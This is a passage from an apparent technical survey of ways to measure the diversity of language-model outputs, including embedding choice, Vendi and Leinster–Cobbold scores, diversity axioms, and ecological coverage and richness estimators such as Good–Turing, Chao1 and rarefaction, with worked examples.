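Two embedding models can give the same outputs different scores. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis with BGE-large, an open model, in place of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. The mean distance for the most varied arrangement fell from 0.311 to 0.266, which is below the second least varied arrangement's score with OpenAI's model. Scores from papers that use different embedding models are therefore not comparable.

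The order of results is more stable. Mean pairwise distance ranked Chen and colleagues' five arrangements identically with both models. Under the Vendi Score, two arrangements in the middle swapped places, although the paper describes the order as unchanged. Those two were almost tied under BGE-large, at 4.14 and 4.13, so the swap matters little in practice.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a larger check, using five embedding models to calculate Vendi Scores for answers from six generation methods on one benchmark of scientific ideas. The method rankings from four of the models had an average correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from their main model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Creative-MAD ranked first with all five models.

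This check was particularly necessary because Creative-MAD itself uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to show each agent the answers least like its own. A method that selects for distance under one embedding model could score well under that model without being more varied in any other sense. Creative-MAD ranked first under four other models, which makes that explanation unlikely, but its lead over the runner-up ranged from 10 to 20 percent.

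The paper's other main claim, that standard debate reduces diversity, is less secure. The five methods other than Creative-MAD had very similar scores, and their order can change even when the rank correlation is high. The table compares standard debate with sampling answers directly from one model, on a scale where five identical answers score 1 and five wholly different ones score 5.

| Embedding model | Direct sampling | Standard debate |
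|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 2.54 | 2.47 |
| Jina-v3 | 2.20 | 2.17 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 2.33 | 2.36 |
| BGE-base | 1.66 | 1.63 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 1.91 | 1.89 |

Debate slightly reduces diversity under four of the embedding models and slightly increases it under one. The reduction also appears on the paper's other benchmarks, so the claim may well be right, but a study with one benchmark and one embedding model could have reported either result. Wang and colleagues guard against this by treating cosine distance under each embedding model as a separate measure and averaging the results.

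## Effective numbers that take similarity into account

Mean pairwise distance accounts for similarity but isn't an effective number. Hill numbers are effective numbers but treat any two types as wholly different. Two families of measures account for similarity by computing an effective number from a table of similarities. Leinster and Cobbold proposed one for ecology, and Friedman and Dieng (2023) introduced the other for machine learning in *The Vendi Score*. The two families can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

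### Leinster and Cobbold's formula

The formula uses the share p_i of each type and a similarity Z_ij between 0 and 1 for every pair of types. Each type has a similarity of 1 to itself. The diversity of order q is

D_q = (Σ p_i (Zp)_i^(q−1))^(1/(1−q)), where (Zp)_i = Σ_j Z_ij p_j

The quantity (Zp)_i is the average similarity between type i and an output picked at random. Leinster and Cobbold call it the type's ordinariness. A type is ordinary if it is common or resembles common types.

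The formula then averages ordinariness over all the outputs and divides 1 by the result. As with Hill numbers, q sets the kind of average, which is harmonic at order 0, geometric at order 1 and arithmetic at order 2. At order infinity, the diversity depends only on the most ordinary type.

If the types share nothing, Z_ij is 0 whenever i and j differ, so (Zp)_i reduces to its one remaining term, p_i. The sum becomes Σ p_i × p_i^(q−1) = Σ p_i^q, and the formula gives the Hill number.

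In the dinner example, the all-pasta model names five dishes, each with a share of 0.2, and any two of them have a similarity of 0.25. Each dish has an ordinariness of 0.2 + 4 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.40, so the model's diversity is 1/0.40 = 2.5 at every order, compared with a Hill number of 5.

Taking account of similarity can change which of two communities is more diverse. Leinster and Cobbold reanalysed counts of six butterfly species from the canopy and understorey of a rainforest in Ecuador. They gave two different species a similarity of 0.5 if they belong to the same genus and 0 otherwise. At order 2, this lowers the canopy's diversity from 3.7 to 2.4, below the understorey's, which falls only from 3.2 to 2.8. The canopy's diversity falls further because most of its butterflies belong to a single genus.

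The formula is also less sensitive to how finely a researcher sorts outputs into types. Suppose three unrelated types have shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and someone splits the largest into two equal types. The Hill number of infinite order doubles from 1.67 to 3.33. If the two new types have a similarity of 0.9, the Leinster–Cobbold diversity rises only to 1.75. Splitting a type into two identical ones leaves this diversity unchanged, a property ecologists call the identical-species principle.

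A researcher who cannot sort outputs into types can treat each of the n outputs as its own type, with a share of 1/n. Leinster and Cobbold did this with DNA sequences from gut bacteria, most of which have no agreed species classification.

### Building the Vendi Score

Suppose a model gives four answers to a prompt, A1, A2, B1 and B2. A1 and A2 are near-duplicates, and so are B1 and B2. The similarity is 0.9 within each pair and 0.1 between answers from different pairs. Calculating the Vendi Score takes four steps.

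1. Write the similarities as a matrix K.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |

2. Divide every entry by N, the number of outputs, here 4. The diagonal entries now add up to 1.
3. Find the eigenvalues of K/N. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix rescales without otherwise changing, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For example, multiplying any row of K by (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.1, so the eigenvalue is 2.1/4 = 0.525.

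| Eigenvector | What it represents | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | What all four answers share | 0.525 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | The contrast between the pairs | 0.425 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | The difference between A1 and A2 | 0.025 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | The difference between B1 and B2 | 0.025 |

4. Treat the eigenvalues λ_i as if they were shares, and take the exponential of their Shannon entropy, exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i). The entropy is 0.886, so the Vendi Score is 2.43.

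The eigenvalues can serve as shares because they add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is 1, and are never negative if the similarity function is positive semidefinite. Cosine similarity meets this condition, but a table of similarities from an LLM judge may not. Leinster and Cobbold's formula does not require it, and even allows A to resemble B more than B resembles A, as with one-way entailment.

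Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, extended the score to other orders by putting the eigenvalues into the Hill formula:

Vendi of order q = (Σ λ_i^q)^(1/(1−q))

They justify this with a theorem about the case in which outputs of the same type are identical and outputs of different types share nothing. The matrix K then consists of square blocks of ones, with zeros everywhere else. A block with M rows has one eigenvalue of M, and the rest are zero. After division by N, each type contributes one nonzero eigenvalue, M/N, which is its share of the outputs. For the lasagne-heavy model, these eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so its Vendi Scores equal its Hill numbers.

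When outputs are partly similar, the theorem does not apply and the eigenvalues no longer correspond to types. In the four-answer example, the largest eigenvalue corresponds to what all the answers share.

The choice of order greatly affects the score when answers are near-duplicates. The four answers, which form two near-duplicate pairs, have a Vendi Score of 4 at order 0, 2.43 at order 1, 2.19 at order 2 and 1.90 at infinite order. Based on experiments with image generators, Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplicates. Low orders are sensitive to rare types, but they also inflate small differences. At order 0.1 the four answers score 3.69, almost as if they were all unrelated. Language models often reword the same answer, so a low order could largely measure paraphrasing.

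### What separates the two measures at order 2

At order 2, Leinster and Cobbold's formula simplifies to

D_2 = 1 ÷ Σ_i Σ_j p_i Z_ij p_j

The double sum is the mean similarity between two outputs picked at random with replacement. If distance is 1 minus similarity, it equals 1 − Q, where Q is Rao's quadratic entropy. For n outputs, each treated as its own type, Q is the mean pairwise distance times (n − 1)/n, so

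D_2 = 1 ÷ (1 − mean pairwise distance × (n − 1)/n)

For a fixed number of outputs, this measure therefore ranks sets in the same order as mean pairwise distance. It changes the units to effective numbers but adds no information.

The Vendi Score of order 2 is 1 ÷ Σ λ_i². In any symmetric matrix, the squared eigenvalues add up to the same total as the squared entries. The entries of K/N are k_ij/N, so

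Vendi of order 2 = 1 ÷ (Σ_i Σ_j k_ij² / N²)

The order-2 score is 1 divided by the mean squared similarity. *Towards a Scalable Reference-Free Evaluation of Generative Models* (2024) points out that a program can calculate it without finding any eigenvalues.

The two measures therefore differ at order 2 only in whether the similarities are squared. Squaring shrinks every similarity between 0 and 1, but it shrinks weak ones proportionally more: 0.9 becomes 0.81, while 0.25 becomes 0.06. The Vendi Score uses the squared values, so near-duplicates lower it substantially and weak resemblances have little effect. This difference is enough to reverse the ranking of two dinner models.

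| Order q | Lasagne-heavy (both measures) | All-pasta (Leinster–Cobbold) | All-pasta (Vendi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Infinity | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

At order 1, the lasagne-heavy model is more diverse by Leinster and Cobbold's measure and less diverse by the Vendi Score. At order 2, the two models are equally diverse by Leinster and Cobbold's measure, as they were by mean pairwise distance, but their values differ at the other orders.

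Changing the order does not always help. The previous section's two sets of six story premises, one with two ideas and one with six, had the same mean pairwise distance of 0.30. Every premise in both sets has an ordinariness of 0.75, so both have a Leinster–Cobbold diversity of 1.33 at every order. The Vendi Score of order 1 is 2.07 for the set with two ideas and 2.62 for the set with six. The Vendi Score can separate them because the mean of the squared similarities equals the square of their mean plus their variance, and the variance is higher in a set that mixes near-duplicates with unrelated outputs than in a set of moderately similar outputs.

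Friedman and Dieng give another argument for eigenvalues, using objects that differ in shape and colour. The same argument works for stories that are either tragedies or comedies, set either at sea or in a city. Two stories have a similarity of 1 if both features match, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does. One model writes two tragedies at sea and two comedies in a city. Another writes one story of each possible combination. The mean similarity is 0.5 for both models, so Leinster and Cobbold's measure gives both a 2, although the second has written four different kinds of story. The Vendi Score is 2 for the first model and 2.83 for the second.

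### The number of modes depends on the scale

Researchers often interpret these scores as a count of distinct ideas or modes. *Be More Diverse than the Most Diverse* (2024), for example, uses the term "mode count" for 1 divided by the mean squared similarity. The interpretation is exact when all similarities are 0 or 1, but embedding similarities are usually between 0 and 1.

The four answers in two near-duplicate pairs show how much the scores can change with the similarity values. A reader would probably count two ideas in them. The table compares the original similarities with a case in which the similarity across pairs is 0.6 instead of 0.1, as it might be if all the answers shared a topic.

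| Measure | Across-pair similarity 0.1 | Across-pair similarity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Leinster–Cobbold, any order | 1.90 | 1.29 |
| Vendi, order 1 | 2.43 | 1.99 |
| Vendi, order 2 | 2.19 | 1.58 |

The Vendi Score of 1.99 is close to the correct count of two only by coincidence. Differences within the pairs raise the score, resemblance across pairs lowers it, and here the two effects cancel. In the first case, the small differences within pairs account for most of the excess over 2. If the members of each pair were identical, the score would be 1.99 instead of 2.43.

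The count also depends on the scale of similarity, even when the answers stay the same. A common way to convert a distance d into a similarity is exp(−u × d), where a larger u makes similarity fall faster. If d is the cosine distance between embeddings of length 1, this is the Gaussian kernel, and u sets its bandwidth. The next table applies this formula to the second case, with distances of 0.1 within pairs and 0.4 between pairs.

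| u | Similarity within pairs | Similarity across pairs | Leinster–Cobbold | Vendi, order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.23 | 1.87 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 2.13 | 3.25 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 2.85 | 3.73 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 3.97 | 4.00 |

The effective number of ideas in the same four answers ranges from one to four, depending on u. If the pairs were much further apart relative to the distances within them, both measures would stay close to 2 over a wide range of u. A count that stays steady as the scale changes is good evidence of real clusters, and much stronger evidence than a count from a single scale.

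Published scores also depend on how similarity is measured. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of vibe coding (building software by describing it to an AI), reports an order-2 Vendi Score of 12.0 for 73 website designs. When the designs are sorted into six visual clusters and each unclustered site counts as its own group, the order-2 Hill number is 6.0. The Vendi Score rises to 16.3 when the comparison uses only the shortest crop of each page, although the paper describes the score as needing no tunable parameters.

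The choice of similarity function also determines what kind of diversity the score measures. Friedman and Dieng scored sets of five captions for the same photograph, measuring similarity by overlap in phrases of one to four words. Captions by five people scored 4.88 out of 5, while a captioning model with a standard decoding method produced the equivalent of about three distinct captions. Five people describing one photograph presumably mention many of the same things, so the 4.88 mostly reflects varied wording. A similarity function based on embeddings would probably give a much lower score. Wang and colleagues describe both kinds of similarity as options for language-model outputs, so the "Vendi Scores" in two papers can measure quite different properties.

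The scale also differs between embedding models, so Nguyen and colleagues recalculated their Vendi Scores with five different ones, and *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares systems only on scores from the same embedding model. Both precautions make a ranking of systems more reliable, but the score is still not a count of ideas.

### Objections from ecology

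Ecologists disagree about how the replication principle should apply to measures that account for similarity. For Hill numbers, pooling two equally large and equally diverse collections doubles the diversity if they have no species in common. Leinster and Cobbold also require species in different collections to be totally dissimilar. In 2014 the ecologists Chun-Huo Chiu and Anne Chao proposed a rival extension of Hill numbers that keeps the original principle, requiring only that the collections share no species.

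No diversity measure can satisfy both the original replication principle and the identical-species principle. Suppose one model always answers "lasagne" and another always answers "lasagna", and a researcher lists the two spellings as separate types with a similarity of 1. Pooling the answers doubles the diversity under the original replication principle, but under the identical-species principle the pool is no more diverse than either model alone.

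The purpose of the measure determines which principle to give up. A second species that does the same job as the first adds nothing to what an ecosystem does today, but it might survive a drought that kills the first, so a measure of resilience could reasonably count both. Someone asking a language model for ideas gains nothing from a second spelling or a paraphrase, so the identical-species principle suits output diversity better. Researchers could also use Chiu and Chao's measure if they merged equivalent outputs first, but they would again face the problem of sorting outputs into types.

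Chiu and Chao also objected that Leinster and Cobbold's measure may barely respond to species' shares when the similarities come from traits. This can happen because high similarities limit the measure's range. If every pair of types has a similarity of at least s, every type has an ordinariness of at least s, and the diversity cannot exceed 1/s at any order. With similarities of 0.7 or more, the maximum is about 1.43, however many outputs there are.

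Embeddings of answers to one prompt often fall in this range. In the study of agent groups that wrote 50 research proposals per topic, mean distances of 0.225 to 0.311 convert to only 1.28 to 1.44 effective proposals. The conversion doesn't change the differences between groups, but it also doesn't show that 50 proposals contained fewer than two ideas.

The low diversity values come from the way distance is converted into similarity, and a steeper conversion removes them. For example, similarity can fall exponentially with distance and be set to zero beyond a cut-off, so that sufficiently different types count as wholly different. Researchers still have to choose the steepness or the cut-off. A histogram of the similarities, drawn before calculating diversity, shows whether almost every pair counts as nearly identical.

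The most general objection is that similarity is arbitrary and makes diversity too subjective. Leinster and Cobbold reply that diversity depends on which characteristics matter, so different choices of similarity should give different answers. For example, strains of the malaria parasite look almost identical across the whole genome, but they differ much more in the part that determines how the immune system recognises them, which is the only part that matters to a researcher studying immunity. They also point out that measures without a similarity table assume that different species have nothing in common.

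The reply is convincing about the kind of similarity, because a programmer who wants different algorithms and a teacher who wants different explanations should use different similarity functions. It is less convincing about the scale, since a researcher may know that meaning matters and still have no reason to prefer u = 5 to u = 10. Leinster and Cobbold suggest plotting diversity against both q and u, which shows whether a conclusion depends on either choice. Papers on language models could at least report the score at several scales.

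### Axioms that a diversity measure might satisfy

Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2025), in *Measuring Diversity: Axioms and Challenges*, propose three requirements for a fixed number of outputs:

- **Monotonicity:** increasing any distance, with the others unchanged, increases diversity.
- **Uniqueness:** replacing a distinct output with a copy of another output reduces diversity.
- **Continuity:** small changes in distance cause only small changes in diversity.

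None of the existing measures they examined meets all three. The Vendi Score of order 1 fails monotonicity. In their example, three points lie on a circle, and moving one further from the other two lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916. The example relies on a negative cosine similarity, which is uncommon among answers to the same prompt, but the failure also occurs with ordinary similarity values.

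Suppose stories A and B have a similarity of 0, and story C has a similarity of 0.7 to each. The Vendi Score is 1.93. If the similarity of A and B rises to 0.1, the score rises to 2.01, although no pair has become less alike. When A and B have a similarity of 0, C is almost entirely a blend of them, so it adds very little. Once they overlap, a blend of them accounts for less of C, so C adds more. The Vendi Score measures how many independent directions the outputs span, which usually, but not always, increases as the outputs become less alike.

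Leinster and Cobbold's measure satisfies monotonicity, and so does the Vendi Score of order 2 if no similarity is negative. Both fail uniqueness. For example, if one of three points lies between the other two but close to one of them, replacing it with a copy of the nearer point can raise the score, because the copy is further from the third point.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed two measures that satisfy all three axioms, but both are NP-hard, meaning that no known method calculates them efficiently for large sets. Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Kernel Diversity*, found one that a computer can approximate quickly when the outputs are points in ordinary space, as embeddings are. Each output becomes a mound of volume 1 centred on its embedding, and the diversity is the volume that the mounds cover together. Two outputs at distance r have a diversity of

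1 + r ÷ √(r² + 4σ²)

where σ sets the scale. The result is 1.45 if r equals σ and 1.98 if r is ten times σ. This measure also depends on a scale, but the formula makes the dependence explicit. Ban and colleagues also show that restricting the inputs to points in ordinary space doesn't make the Vendi Score satisfy the axioms.

The axioms have a drawback for language models. Mironov and Prokhorenkova prove that any measure with uniqueness and continuity cannot depend on which outputs have duplicates. Such a measure gives the lasagne-heavy model the same score as the balanced one, because both name the same five dishes in ten answers. This suits a collection of candidate drug molecules, where extra copies are useless, much better than it suits a model that gives most of its users the same answer. Failing the uniqueness axiom is therefore not a good reason to reject a measure of output diversity.

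### Whether the Vendi Score adds information in practice

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures on collections of 10,000 items whose diversity they controlled. Within each series of five collections, they varied only one property: the number of categories, the evenness of their shares or how widely the categories were spread. They then checked whether each measure ranked the five correctly. They ran one version of the test on simulated points and another on Wikipedia sentences sorted by topic.

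The Vendi Scores of order 1 and order 2 both did better than mean pairwise distance on all three properties. On the Wikipedia sentences, the average rank correlation was 0.77 for the order-1 score, while the correlation for mean pairwise distance was about half what it had been on simulated points. Su and colleagues recommend against mean pairwise distance. Their criticism also applies to Leinster and Cobbold's measure at order 2, which gives the same ranking as mean pairwise distance when both use the same similarities.

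Graph Entropy was the best measure overall, at 0.88. It treats the embeddings as a network and calculates an entropy from the network's structure. No measure responded to only one of the three properties, so no single measure can be used to tell whether a model has lost types or only become less even. Results also varied with the embedding model: mean pairwise distance tracked the number of topics and their evenness weakly with one model and reasonably well with another. The ranking of measures may not hold for ten answers to one prompt, which are very different from the thousands of encyclopedia sentences on 10 to 50 topics used in this test.

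Other studies found that the Vendi Score and mean similarity are almost interchangeable. Koddenbrock, Rapp and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Diversity Collapse and Validating Mask-Conditioned Diffusion for Labeled Microtubule Microscopy*, trained a model to generate microscope images of microtubules, protein filaments found in cells. They compared the two scores at 161 points during training. The correlation had an absolute value of 0.98 overall and at least 0.97 in the early, middle and late stages. Selecting by either score gave the same version of the model in all eight training runs.

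That study concerns very similar images, and its real microscope images had an average similarity of 0.88. When similarities vary little, their mean almost determines their mean square, so the two measures can disagree only slightly. The similarities between answers to one prompt can also fall in a narrow range. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) reports that the Vendi Score and average cosine distance followed the same trend in three Llama models' internal representations of text. Karouzos and colleagues calculate both scores from the same similarity matrix and say that agreement between them is expected, so it isn't independent confirmation.

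Average dissimilarity and the Vendi Score are most likely to conflict when a model produces clusters of near-copies. Friedman and Dieng compared programs that generate molecules, using 2,500 valid molecules from each. One of the older programs was among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but was the least diverse by the Vendi Score, because it had produced many exact or near duplicates among molecules that were otherwise unalike. A language model that alternates between a few stock answers could produce the same pattern, so the outputs are worth reading whenever average dissimilarity is high and the Vendi Score is low.

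## Sample size, coverage and outputs not yet seen

The measures so far describe the outputs in a sample, but researchers usually want to know about the model, which may be able to produce many types that the sample missed. Comparing models using equal numbers of outputs is still unfair, because a sample misses more of a varied model's types than of a narrow model's.

Suppose a varied model gives 100 equally common answers to a prompt and a narrow model gives 20. The varied model is five times as diverse, but the difference looks much smaller in a small sample.

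| Answers drawn from each model | Types seen, varied model | Types seen, narrow model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 18.2 | 12.8 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 19.9 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

*Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation* (Chao and Jost, 2012) describes the same problem in ecology, where a sample of a given size may fully characterise a community with few species but not one with many. Studies of language models often fall near the top of this table. NoveltyBench, for example, drew ten outputs per prompt, so no model could show more than ten types.

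### Estimating coverage from types seen once

Coverage is the share of a model's total output probability that belongs to types already in the sample. If coverage is 0.9, the next output has a one in ten chance of belonging to a new type.

According to Gotelli, Chao and Colwell (2024), in *Measuring and Estimating Species Richness, Taxonomic and Phylogenetic Diversity*, Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out how to estimate the probability of unseen types while working as codebreakers in the Second World War. They realized that rare types carry nearly all the information about unseen ones.

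To see why, take one answer at random out of a sample of n. Its type is new to the remaining answers only if it appeared exactly once in the sample. If f₁ is the number of types that appeared once, the chance of this is f₁/n. The removed answer is as good as a fresh draw, so f₁/n also estimates the chance that the next answer will be a new type. This gives the Good–Turing estimate:

coverage = 1 − f₁/n

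Strictly, the argument applies to a sample of n − 1 answers. Chao and Jost's estimator corrects for this by also using f₂, the number of types that appeared exactly twice:

coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ ÷ ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)

In the earlier 20-answer example, model A named six dishes once and two dishes twice. After post-training, model B named four dishes once and one dish twice.

- Model A: 1 − 0.30 × 114/118 = 0.71
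- Model B: 1 − 0.20 × 76/78 = 0.81

About 29 percent of model A's future answers would therefore name a new dish, compared with 19 percent of model B's. With only 20 answers, each estimate has a standard error of more than 0.1, so this gap could be due to chance.

### Estimating the number of missing types

Coverage doesn't show how many types are missing, because the remaining 29 percent could belong to three dishes or three hundred. The Chao1 estimator gives a lower bound on the total:

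richness = types seen + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² ÷ (2f₂)

The bound comes from comparing three expected counts.

1. In n answers, a type with probability p appears zero times with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, once with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ and twice with probability (n(n − 1)/2)p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻². Summing each of these over all types gives the expected values of f₀ (the number of missing types), f₁ and f₂.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ is at most Σ (1 − p)ⁿ times Σ p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻².
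3. Written in terms of the expected counts, this says that (f₁/n)² is at most f₀ × 2f₂/(n(n − 1)). Rearranging gives f₀ ≥ ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂).

Gotelli and colleagues note that the bound is nearly exact if the missing species are, on average, about as common as those seen once. In their New England example, 20,225 museum records of ants include 127 species. The Chao1 estimate is about 135 species, and eight further species live in suitable habitat in neighbouring New York and Quebec.

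Chao1 estimates a total of 19.6 dishes for model A and 13.6 for model B. Post-training reduced the number of dishes seen by 45 percent but the estimated total by only 30 percent. However, the standard errors of the two estimates are about 10 and 12 dishes. Model B named its favourite dish in 14 answers. If one of those answers had instead repeated a dish that it named only once, its estimate would fall from 13.6 to 8.1. Twenty answers are therefore too few to show how much richness changed.

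McCabe and colleagues estimated the number of distinct meanings in a model's answers by dividing the number seen by the Good–Turing coverage. This gives 15.7 for model A and 7.5 for model B, well below Chao1. The method treats coverage as the fraction of types seen, but Good–Turing estimates the total probability of those types. The two are equal only if the missing types are as common, on average, as those already seen, and they are usually rarer. The formula also fails when every answer is different, because estimated coverage is then zero, so McCabe and colleagues combine it with a second estimate based on how strongly the answers entail each other.

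Another approach is to predict how many new types a larger sample would contain. In the early 1940s, after trapping butterflies in Malaya for two years, the naturalist Alexander Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find in two more. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2016) answers this with a formula that Good and Toulmin later derived. Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, so the formula predicts 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75 new species.

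This formula works well until the sample has doubled, and then becomes unstable. Smoothed versions can predict further, but Orlitsky and colleagues prove that no method can predict reliably beyond a certain multiple of the sample size, and that this multiple grows with the logarithm of the sample size.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a smoothed version to estimate how many mathematical theorems a model can name. They sent 30,000 requests for 20 theorems each, checked the names against sources such as Wikipedia, and extrapolated to 100 times as many answers. GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o (868 versus 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 versus 1,189).

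The reversal shows that a count of types seen can mislead, but the estimated totals are doubtful too. The natural logarithm of 600,000 answers is about 13, so extrapolating by a factor of 100 is probably far beyond the range with any guarantee. The method also assumes that the answers are independent draws, while a model listing 20 theorems normally avoids repeating itself. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) cautions more generally that many different communities are consistent with the same sample, so the data alone can't determine the rare species.

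### Equal size or equal coverage

Rarefaction avoids predicting unseen types. It cuts larger samples down until they are comparable with the smallest. The traditional method cuts them to a common size m, and Hurlbert's formula gives the expected number of types without any actual resampling:

expected types = types seen − the sum, over all types, of the chance that m answers picked from the sample miss that type

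If a type appears X times among n answers, the chance that a random subsample of m answers contains none of that type is the number of ways to choose m answers from the other n − X, divided by the number of ways to choose m from all n.

Comparing samples of equal size is much better than not correcting for size at all. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) compares the entropy of the words used by groups of agents in runs of different lengths. Entropy depended strongly on the amount of text, and sampling the same number of tokens from each run greatly weakened this dependence. However, the calculation used only the 200 most common words in each run, so it could not account for rarer words.

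Chao and Jost instead cut samples to equal coverage. Their data include two beetle samples from Osa in Costa Rica. The sample from second-growth forest (regrown after clearing) has 976 beetles and 93 percent coverage, while the one from old-growth forest has 237 beetles and 65 percent coverage. Applying the formulas to these counts gives three different comparisons.

| Samples compared | Second-growth species | Old-growth species |
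|---|---|---|
| All beetles caught | 140 | 112 |
| Equal size (237 beetles) | 70 | 112 |
| Equal coverage (65 percent) | about 31 | 112 |

Comparisons at equal sample size and at equal coverage both suggest that the old-growth forest is richer. If it is, the raw counts rank the sites in the wrong order. The forest's lead is much smaller at equal sample size than at equal coverage.

The argument for comparing models at equal coverage is based on the replication principle. Twenty answers from the narrow model at the start of this section cover 64 percent of its output on average and include 12.8 types. The varied model needs about 102 answers to reach the same coverage, and those answers include 64 types on average, exactly five times as many. *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers* (Chao, Gotelli and colleagues, 2013) notes that expected richness satisfies this principle at equal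 coverage but not at equal size.

According to Chao and Jost, comparing communities at equal coverage also discards less data than comparing them at equal sample size, and it lets researchers rank the communities correctly with greater efficiency. Researchers can avoid discarding any data by sampling each community until they reach a target coverage. This would suit language models well, since generating more outputs is much easier than collecting more specimens in the field.

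Roswell, Cariveau and Winfree (2015) argue in *The advantages of unequal sampling effort for measuring species richness* that collecting data in the same way does not make them comparable. In *A conceptual guide to measuring species diversity*, Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree recommend comparing Hill numbers at equal coverage rather than at equal effort or equal sample size. They also tested estimates of total diversity on bee samples from four sites. According to *Estimating Mean Rarity*, the MeanRarity software guide to their analysis, these estimates seemed as unreliable as the uncorrected samples for judging relative differences between sites.

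Comparing models at equal coverage still requires a reasonably large sample. Reducing model B's sample to model A's estimated coverage of 0.71 leaves only three or four answers, with an average of two dishes, compared with 11 dishes for model A. If model A's true coverage were 0.75, model B's reduced sample would contain nine or ten answers and an average of 3.6 dishes. Gotelli and colleagues advise at least 20 to 50 individuals per sample for rarefaction, and preferably many more.

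### Which Hill numbers depend most on sample size

Richness, the Hill number of order 0, is the most sensitive to sample size because a type seen once counts as much as a type seen a thousand times. At order 2, missing rare types hardly matters, since their squared shares are tiny. The sample does introduce another bias, because each answer matches itself. On average, the Simpson concentration in a sample of n answers is

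true concentration + (1 − true concentration)/n

If the true concentration is 0.50, a sample of 20 gives 0.525 on average, which is 5 percent too high. If the true concentration is 0.05, the average is 0.0975, which makes the model look about half as diverse as it is. The bias at order 2 is therefore mild only if the sample is large compared with the effective number of types.

This bias is easy to remove by counting matches only between separate answers, as mean pairwise distance leaves out self-pairs. For order 1, the Chao–Shen estimator scales each type's share by the estimated coverage, then gives more weight to types that a sample would probably have missed. The table shows these corrections for the 20-answer example, with Chao1 used at order 0.

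| Order q | Model A: sample | Model A: corrected | Model B: sample | Model B: corrected | Loss: sample | Loss: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 19.6 | 6 | 13.6 | 45% | 30% |
| 1 | 9.5 | 14.7 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 69% | 70% |
| 2 | 8.3 | 13.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 76% | 85% |

Model B's order-2 score barely changes because its most common dish dominates the calculation. Model A's score rises by more than half, so the uncorrected scores understated the loss of diversity at order 2. The apparent improvement at order 0 is much less trustworthy, given the standard errors.

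McCabe and colleagues tested such corrections on real answers from five models to questions from four datasets. They calculated entropy from ten answers, then compared it with a reference value based on 100 answers and the models' probabilities. The uncorrected entropy was too low on average. In all 20 combinations of model and dataset, the Chao–Shen correction reduced the mean squared error, and their own version reduced it further. On biomedical questions answered by Gemma 3, the error fell from 1.79 to 1.10 with the Chao–Shen correction and to 0.69 with theirs. The reference value could miss rare meanings, but such consistent results are good evidence that ten answers are too few for uncorrected entropy. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026), which develops a similar correction, reports the largest gains at the smallest sample sizes.

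### Sample size and the Vendi Score

A Vendi Score can't exceed the number of outputs, because n outputs give at most n nonzero eigenvalues. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 outputs per prompt, so 16 is the highest possible score in their study. A study with 100 outputs per prompt could report a score of up to 100, so the two studies' scores aren't comparable.

The dependence remains even when scores are far below the maximum. Suppose the squared similarity between two different outputs averages 0.09. Each output also has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the order-2 score is about

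1 ÷ (1/n + (1 − 1/n) × 0.09)

The same model would score 6.8 with 16 outputs, 10.1 with 100 and 11.1 with an unlimited number. Drawing 16 outputs from every model makes the scores comparable, but it still understates the lead of the most varied models.

Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, used photographs to study how the scores depend on sample size. With cosine similarity between embeddings of 768 numbers, the order-1 score had almost levelled off at 5,000 images. With a Gaussian kernel, it was still rising substantially at 20,000, about the largest sample for which the calculation is practical. The order-2 score nearly reached its limit with fewer than 10,000 images under both similarity measures, and they prove that it converges for any valid measure. This is a good reason to report order 2 alongside order 1, although ten or 16 outputs is still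 a small sample for either.

### Seventy million claims at equal coverage

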